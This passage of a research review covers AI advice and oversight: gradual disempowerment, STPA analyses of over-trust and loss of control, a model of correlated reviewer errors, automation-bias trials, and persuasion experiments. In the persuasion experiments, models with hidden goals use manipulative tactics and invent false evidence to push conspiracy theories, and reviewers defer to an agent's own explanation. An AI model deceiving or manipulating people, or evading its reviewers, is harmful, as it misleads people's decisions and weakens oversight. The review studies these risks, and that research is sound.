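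Both designs are meant to stop an oracle from manipulating people into releasing it, and the reasoning for that is sound within its limits. They protect much less against ordinary error. If the minister asked whether exports could continue, "yes" would be on the safe list, and a mistaken "yes" would be enough for the ships to sail.

### Gradual disempowerment

The oracle debate is mostly about the effects of a single answer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens as AI replaces human work and judgement across a whole society. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or AI systems coordinating to seize power.

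According to this argument, these systems serve people because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. It would have much less reason to do so if it relied on taxes from AI profits.

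Competition also discourages close human oversight, because a firm that insists on it may lose business to one that doesn't. When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep it in others, for example when companies that have grown rich through automation spend money to shape laws and public opinion. People might stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks, or they might eventually struggle to afford food and energy. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

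An assistant that only advises could be part of such a process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, but that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to this. It uses the term permanent disempowerment only when people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers the narrower case of one person and an oracle whose influence can grow through its advice. It compares this with habit formation and with markets in which customers find it costly to switch suppliers.

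None of this requires the assistant to say anything false, but it could make false information harder to detect. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over. A ministry that no longer trained anyone to read regional grain reports, for example, would have nobody who could notice that twelve days had become twelve weeks.

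One objection is that people don't generally become disempowered by owning software far better than they are at some task, even when it makes many "decisions" for them. The research group AI Impacts notes this in its summary of a related argument, *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. The point holds for a route planner, whose user chooses the destination and can see whether they have reached it. It is less reassuring when the user also relies on the software to find out whether the goal has been met.

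*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers gradual disempowerment about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to AI need not be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might get them more of what they want, which would increase their effective control. Losing relative influence need not make people poorer either, since the world is not zero-sum. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts for assuming, openly or not, that AI will keep progressing without interruption.

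Perhaps the most practical objection is that people could deal with the problems as they appear. Honest AI advisers might help by telling voters or a company's owners that they were losing influence while they could still reverse the loss. This could well work, but only if the advice is accurate. If the assistants also supplied the evidence that all was well, asking them would not be an independent check.

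### Over-trust in safety engineering

Some engineers have asked how a particular organisation would come to trust a system too much. Barrett and colleagues do this with a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, in which someone fails to act when needed, acts when they shouldn't, acts at the wrong time, or acts for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen.

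In the grain case, the unsafe control action is the failure to order a stop to exports. An analyst using STPA would trace this to the minister's process model, meaning their internal picture of what they control. Barrett and colleagues describe how a controller whose process model overestimates an AI may rely on it for a task beyond its abilities. They also describe controllers who see that they should switch a system off but don't, because their organisation depends on it or they have staked their reputations on it.

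A good record can also lead people to undervalue their safeguards. A ministry that has checked every summary for two years without finding a serious error may decide that the checks are a waste of time. Barrett and colleagues point out that the absence of accidents may be luck, and that organisations often relax their controls after a quiet period. Their analysis leaves out AI that assists the controller, so it does not directly cover the minister's case, but over-trust seems at least as likely there.

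*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA to coding agents inside an AI company and identifies automation bias and delay as causes of failure. In one scenario, the safety team correctly decides to shut an agent down, but only after it has produced harmful output, because the decision had to go through a slow procedure.

The same paper uses another method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for failures that could arise while every component works normally. It suggests that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation along with its code will tend to confirm the explanation, even with plenty of time. It also describes how safeguards can weaken together when staff grant more exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to find anything, and leave review rules unchanged as the workload grows. Each change is reasonable, but they all respond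 to the same pressures and all reduce safety.

These findings remain hypotheses, because the researchers worked from public documents about a generic company and had no operational data. The researchers also explain that nobody can yet calculate the probability of a catastrophic loss of control, because there is no agreed way to divide the process into measurable steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature.

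### A model of flags, reviewers and shared errors

Invented numbers can still show how the parts of such a process affect one another. All the figures in this model are invented.

Suppose a navy uses an assistant to screen cargo ships for weapons parts. One ship in 10,000 carries them. The assistant flags 95% of those ships and 1% of the others. An officer who hears these two percentages may conclude that a flagged ship is almost certainly carrying weapons parts.

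Out of a million ships, 100 carry weapons parts and the assistant flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ships. The probability that a flagged ship is guilty is therefore:

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The flag makes it about 94 times more likely that the ship is carrying weapons parts, so it is a useful reason to look more closely. But if the report to the captain replaces "flagged" with "carrying weapons parts", it gives the captain a false premise. If a second system with the same error rates also flagged the ship, and its errors were independent of the first system's, the probability would rise to about 47%. A second opinion from the same model with the same data might leave it at 0.9%.

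Review by people has a similar weakness. Suppose three reviewers check the report, and each misses 20% of false claims. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same false claim 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, such as a persuasive explanation that all three read first. Each reviewer's 20% then divides into 6% that they all miss together and 14% that are that reviewer's own. The chance that a false claim gets past everyone is approximately:

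0.3 × 0.2 + 0.14³ ≈ 6.3%

This is almost eight times the figure for independent reviewers, even though each reviewer is as accurate as before. Adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same explanation barely helps, but adding a separate check that also misses 20% of false claims, for unrelated reasons, helps a great deal.

| Who checks the claim | False claims that get past every check |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% |
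| Three independent reviewers | 0.8% |
| Three reviewers with 30% of misses in common | 6.3% |
| Four reviewers with 30% of misses in common | 6.0% |
| Three reviewers with 30% of misses in common, plus one independent check | 1.3% |

An organisation that already has several reviewers would therefore usually do better to send someone to inspect the cargo than to add another signature.

A shared cause can also affect many decisions at once. Suppose 100 offices each ask an assistant one question, and each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer. The expected number of wrong answers is one, whether the offices use separate systems with independent errors or one model that gives everyone the same answer. With separate systems, there is a 63% chance of at least one error, but less than a 0.4% chance of five or more, and practically no chance that all 100 answers are wrong. With one model, there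 is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance that all 100 answers are wrong.

Whether this matters depends on how the harm adds up. If each error does the same amount of harm regardless of the others, the average harm is the same with separate systems as with a shared one. But errors can do more harm when they happen together. A country can usually send grain to one province that has run short, but not if every province runs short in the same week. If harm grew with the square of the number of errors, the average would be about 2 units with separate systems and 100 with a shared one. Even a shared model with half the error rate would then do about 25 times as much harm on average as the separate systems.

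*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) similarly argues, without numbers, that AI might make fewer mistakes than people and still cause larger accidents if it underpins connected systems that can fail as a whole. Real offices would fall between the two extremes, because only some kinds of error repeat from one conversation to the next. One advantage of sharing a model is that a single correction can reach everyone who uses it.

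The model leaves out the time each check takes, so it overstates the benefit of the independent check. If inspectors reach the ship in only half of cases before the captain has to act, the 1.3% figure rises to 3.8%, because a late inspection doesn't prevent anything.

It also leaves out feedback from events, which can reveal an error or seem to confirm it. An empty warehouse will eventually expose a wrong figure for grain reserves, but if a wrong forecast of a bank run leads customers to withdraw their money, the forecast will seem correct. People also change their behaviour, so a captain who has boarded fifty innocent ships may stop taking the flags seriously.

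Finally, the model counts every error equally, whether or not anyone can undo it. If the navy boards a wrongly flagged ship, the crew loses an afternoon and the inspectors discover the error when they find tractor parts in the hold. Sinking the ship instead may kill the crew and destroy the evidence of the error.

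## Experiments on whether people follow wrong AI advice

In the navy example, each reviewer missed 20% of false claims, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Researchers can measure something close to this rate by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, either because the system made a mistake or because the researchers planted one, and recording who follows it.

### Automation bias before chatbots

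The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, and much of the early evidence came from aviation and monitoring tasks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises the smaller literature on medicine. In studies reviewed by Goddard and colleagues in 2012, clinicians dropped a correct judgement in favour of wrong computer advice in 6% to 11% of cases. A 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera found that faulty decision support made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

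Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in a mammography experiment, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate. They told 27 radiologists that a new AI product would suggest a rating for each of 50 mammograms. To make the product seem credible, they made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The AI product was fictitious, and a real product that was wrong on 12 mammograms out of 40 would probably not stay in use for long.

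### How to measure reliance

Average accuracy can hide the effect of wrong AI advice, because advice can help people on nine cases and lead them to a wrong answer on the tenth. A good experiment therefore measures accuracy under three conditions: without AI, with correct AI advice and with wrong AI advice.

If people also answer before seeing the advice, researchers can calculate two rates. The over-reliance rate is how often people give up a right first answer when the AI is wrong. The under-reliance rate is how often people whose first answer was wrong fail to adopt the AI's right answer. Researchers can't measure reliance from cases where the person and the AI agree from the start.

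In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 dermatologists from 21 countries. The dermatologists first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI assistant called CORA with passages from its sources, and could change their answers. The researchers planted no errors, so the wrong answers were CORA's own. The results below are calculated from the published counts.

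| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

In the 48 decisions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians gave up the right answer 17 times, an over-reliance rate of 35%. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and physicians failed to adopt the correct answer 61 times, an under-reliance rate of 36%. (Six times, a physician abandoned a right answer that CORA had just confirmed, which neither rate counts.)

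The two rates are almost equal, but physicians lost 61 correct answers to under-reliance and only 17 to over-reliance, because CORA was usually right. CORA alone scored 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better on average by copying it every time. If physicians kept responding to right and wrong answers as they did here, CORA would have to be wrong in nearly half of all cases before it lowered their overall accuracy.

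A high over-reliance rate does not necessarily show poor judgment. Always following a very accurate source can be sensible, yet it gives an over-reliance rate of 100%. The rate measures only how well a person guards against the source's errors.

Percentages from different studies are often not comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. They report automation bias of about 7%, which is the number of correct judgements lost to wrong advice divided by all 560 assisted estimates, including the many where the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the 17 lost answers in the skin study would be 2.3% instead of 35%, so the pathologists did not necessarily resist wrong advice better than the skin specialists.

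### Physicians who had trained to use AI

The most direct test with a widely used chatbot took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In a trial registered as *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they were free to ignore. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

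*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

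These scores cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole loss came from those three cases, where first-choice accuracy was about 29 points lower. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

The Pakistani trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. However, the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below what people achieved unaided. Every participant in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour training course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, but it does show that physicians were still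 vulnerable afterward. The problem also occurred with a newer model than GPT-4o. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1 in which physicians who received only the flawed recommendations scored 7.6 points lower than those who also saw warning cues.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first price that comes to mind for the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five cents.

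In the main experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone, and 238 worked on them with a chatbot beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with the chatbot were more confident than those working alone (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased.

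People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. This figure overstates the advice's effect, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves, and those who asked for help were probably the ones who were stuck. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the wrong advice had no effect when people didn't open the chatbot, it lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points when they did.

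"Surrender" is also an interpretation. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. But some of these people may have thought hard about the explanation and found it convincing. The experiments recorded answers, and could not distinguish people who accepted a wrong answer without much thought from people who considered it carefully.

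The official in the grain case could also have told the minister that nobody could confirm the figure by Friday. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still give that kind of answer when they have advice from an AI. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always allowed participants to decline to answer. They chose details that the AI model would almost always get wrong.

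In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult an AI. In a replication with prewritten wrong answers, these rates were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Participants couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen questions to make the model fail, so believing the model was not unreasonable. Newer models were also right more often on most of the questions they were tested on, although all of them failed on the hardest. Still, an official who asks an assistant to summarise forty reports is much like someone who has forgotten the film, since neither has an answer of their own to defend.

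### What changes the result

**Expertise.** Experienced people are usually misled less by wrong AI advice, but they are still misled. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 37 points among very experienced radiologists and 60 among inexperienced ones. In the tumour study, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography pilot, found no significant difference in error by experience. Among Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

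Time pressure can do harm even when it doesn't make people follow wrong advice more often. Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle, and they followed 72% of the wrong advice, compared with 75% without a limit. However, those who rejected the wrong answer had less time to find the right one. Only 6% of consultations that produced wrong advice ended with a correct answer, compared with 20% across all the experiments. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that time pressure did not make pathologists give up correct judgements more often, but the resulting errors were larger and the AI's estimate had more influence. The official's Friday deadline might therefore matter mostly because it leaves no time to work out the reserve from the regional reports.

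Money makes people somewhat more careful. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, down from 5.4 without the money, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. They still almost never admitted that they didn't know. In a later experiment with a reminder of the money before every question, participants with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people who faced the same stakes without AI.

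When Shaw and Nave combined payment with immediate feedback on each answer, people rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%. Their design can't separate the two effects, but another study suggests that feedback has a large one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. With feedback after each conversation, people came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the assistant that had always been wrong 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for, so it was more persistent than one that had simply made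 a mistake.

Unlike puzzle-solvers, who get feedback within seconds, the ministry doesn't find out that the advice was wrong until a warehouse is empty. By then, the same assistant may have supplied figures for a dozen other decisions.

**Earlier correct answers.** Jones and colleagues found that reliance on an assistant was high from the beginning and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. A good record helped AI advisers more than human ones, and people followed AI advisers more often overall (83% compared with 65%). But each person had only five conversations. None of these experiments involved an assistant that had been right nearly every day for a year, the situation in which safety engineers worry most about complacency.

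*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent prose may make wrong advice more convincing, but the studies covered in *Augmentation or erosion?* did not test this directly. When CORA was wrong and physicians judged that none of its cited sources supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support it, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. No source could have established a wrong answer, so the physicians were probably swayed by passages about the right disease or drug that didn't settle the question.

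The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations at random, so physicians may have judged a source supportive because they already found the answer plausible. But the result fits an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Citations are supposed to help readers check the assistant's answers, but they may make readers who only glance at them less likely to check.

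Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people using a language model that researchers had seeded with plausible misinformation. Those who relied on the model most tended to paste whole paragraphs and to skip understanding the task first. Some accepted the misinformation even after hesitating over it.

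### When people ignore good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake avoid it even when this makes their decisions worse. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation", a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. Both findings could be true if people prefer an algorithm until they see it make a mistake. Jones and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they gave people feedback.

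For numerical estimates, researchers measure the pull of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an official first guesses that reserves will last six weeks, gets an estimate of twelve from an assistant and settles on nine, the weight given to the advice is (9 − 6) ÷ (12 − 6) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the official ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. When an adviser is independent and about as accurate as the person asking, a weight of around 0.5 is usually sensible. On average, people give advice a weight of only about 0.3, which limits the influence of good figures as well as bad ones. A study of general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk found a higher weight of 0.54. Both weights come from earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues review.

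Medical trials provide some of the strongest evidence that people miss out on benefits AI could give them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians randomly assigned access to GPT-4 did not show significantly better diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. *AI Consilium* describes two later trials in which AI did help. In one, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. In the other, published in 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own view. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. They may have distrusted correct answers or failed to ask the questions that would have produced them.

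*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, found no sign that physicians were copying AI. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient from the notes of those who hadn't. This is useful evidence against wholesale copying in real practice, but the trial did not deliberately add errors to the chatbot's assessments, and a physician who accepted one wrong assessment in fifty would hardly have changed the overall pattern of the notes.

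Under-reliance is therefore a real problem, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers have studied it less than over-reliance. But it gives little reason to expect people to reject false premises, because they can be too sceptical and too trusting within the same half-hour. The skin specialists rejected more than a third of the good corrections they received, yet still gave up more than a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

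### From one person to a ministry

These experiments measure the second link of the chain, whether a person believes a false statement, and part of the fourth, whether they act on it. They do this well for one person working alone. Several features of the designs make it hard to apply the percentages to an organisation, since some would lead to overestimates and others to underestimates.

Participants often had little opportunity to check the AI's advice. Chanda and colleagues told physicians not to consult colleagues or textbooks, and Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside help. Laboratory figures may therefore overstate the danger in situations where checking is easy, such as when an official can telephone a warehouse to confirm a claim. But the physicians in Pakistan had their usual reference sources, and their accuracy still fell.

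The stakes were also low, since a wrong answer cost participants a few cents or harmed a hypothetical patient. People would presumably take more care with decisions about a national food supply, but the payment experiments suggest that they would make fewer mistakes without becoming reliable. None of these studies reproduced the other pressures of real decisions, such as a minister waiting for an answer.

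Error rates were also mostly artificial. The advice was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, three of six medical cases in the group given flawed advice, about half of the puzzles and nearly all of the film questions. A good assistant in 2026 should make far fewer mistakes on routine work, so people would encounter false statements less often. They might also be less likely to notice one, since they would have so little practice. Experiments with frequent errors can't show how large that effect is.

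The biggest omission from these experiments is the influence of other people. General practice trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, thought that having few colleagues nearby to ask made them more likely to accept an AI's suggestion without checking it. Colleagues could well help, but a second official who defers to the first adds no protection. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need to test whole teams in which some members read the original reports and others read only a summary of them.

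## Experiments in which the AI tries to steer people

Most of the assistants in those experiments gave a wrong answer and did little to defend it. In other studies, researchers told a model to change what people believe or choose. These studies measure three things that are easy to confuse. An attempt is when the model tries to persuade or manipulate someone. Belief change is a shift in what that person thinks, usually measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Action change is a difference in what people do, such as signing a petition or spending money. Beliefs can change without actions changing, as when an official comes to believe that grain reserves are ample but still doesn't let a grain ship leave.

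### Political opinions

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared participants' agreement with the position to that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

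A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved average agreement by 11.8 points, for example from 50 to about 62. This does not mean that 12% of people changed sides. Conversations with the model moved opinion much more than a written message from it did.

Models persuaded people more by supplying facts than by using psychological techniques. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving models personal information about the user never added more than one point. Training for persuasion added much more for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, which raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o.

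The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An automated checker rated 81% of claims across the study as accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate.

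The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

A later contest between AI and human experts also suggests that the number of checkable claims matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

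People in these conversations were poor at noticing falsehoods. When a larger share of a persuader's claims were inaccurate, people were barely more likely to think the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

### Conspiracy theories

Political opinions are rarely just true or false, so these shifts don't show how easily a model can spread a false premise. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects in both directions.

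When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points. The model could still mislead people by presenting suggestive facts without their context, as the grain summary could mislead the minister with a correct national average.

In the last experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. The results below are for conversations in which the models were told to promote the theory.

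| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, so a model's refusal can make a large difference. Of the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect, though the differences were fairly small.

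When a model corrected the false claims straight after the conversation, belief in the theories fell below its starting level. These conditions favoured correction, because the researchers knew who had heard false claims and could respond at once. Conversations promoting a theory produced no statistically clear increase in people's willingness to post in support of it, even with the models that raised belief most. The third link of the chain may therefore be weaker than the second on social media, though an official who has to send a summary to the minister has less choice about whether to pass information on.

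### Choices about money and health

Shopping experiments measure action more clearly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that ranked these titles higher, 22.4% of people chose one. Only slightly more did (26.8%) with a chatbot that just listed them first, but 61.2% did when the chatbot was told to promote them. Warning people and labelling the books as sponsored only reduced this to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. A chatbot told to hide its intent persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but its promotion was harder to detect.

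In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz with two options per question, which gave them a reason to resist being misled. People chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, compared with 35.4% when a paid human did. Some would have chosen the wrong answer without any persuasion, and Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on.

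*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more harmful options, but the choices were hypothetical. In financial scenarios, about 60% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option when the assistant had a hidden aim. For a neutral assistant, the paper reports 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics did not significantly increase harmful shifts. The trial had only 233 participants, so the overall difference is more reliable than the exact percentages. In 2024, Anthropic ran a related test of whether a model could steer people towards a wrong business decision.

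*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in a more realistic setting, a Chinese hospital, where nobody told the chatbot to steer anyone. The experiment covered more than 10,000 visits and randomly offered patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings to antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this slant to developers' caution about legal liability.

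Offering patients the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and increased the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients used the chatbot, so the estimated effects on those who did were much larger, with prescriptions falling by 27 points and tests rising by 16. The experiment shows that a developer's general caution can change prescribing and testing even though a physician makes the final decision. It doesn't show that the advice was false or harmful, because some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary.

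### Why attempts don't predict beliefs or actions

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured the AI's attempts to manipulate people, as well as people's beliefs and actions. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and deception is one form of it. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro.

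One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A second group talked with a model that had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A third read cards that made a one-sided case. People then had a chance to act, for example by signing a petition, asking to see a financial adviser or giving up part of a bonus payment. The table compares the two AI groups with the group that read cards.

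| Field | Change in belief | Agreeing to sign a petition or see an adviser | Committing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | AI more effective | AI more effective | No clear difference |
| Finance | AI more effective | No clear difference | AI more effective |
| Health | Mixed | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, compared with 8.8% when given only the goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions.

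One reason is that some tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while vilifying other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model may use guilt because someone is already resisting. Another reason is that a model can persuade people with a large number of selected facts, which would not show up in a count of manipulative tactics. Attempt rates still matter when they are very low, as GPT-5.2's refusals showed, but models often comply. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots carried out the assigned persuasion task in every conversation.

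How much an AI changes people's beliefs is also a poor guide to whether they will act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested models that asked 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed attitudes most did not gain the most signatures. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The two experiments compared only 15 and eight conditions respectively, so they could have missed a moderate relationship between attitude change and signing.

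The difference makes sense if the two effects occur in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. Similarly, a minister who already wants to export grain might sign without any change of belief if given a reason to do so today.

### Why results don't carry over between fields

The DeepMind model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made it more cautious about health, and people did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The health cards it was compared with, which were presented as coming from focus groups, were also unusually persuasive. That could partly explain the model's weak result in health.

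The results in India also usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. A test on British voters is therefore weak evidence of how an Indian investor, or a minister anywhere, would respond to the same model.

### Whether persuasion works at scale

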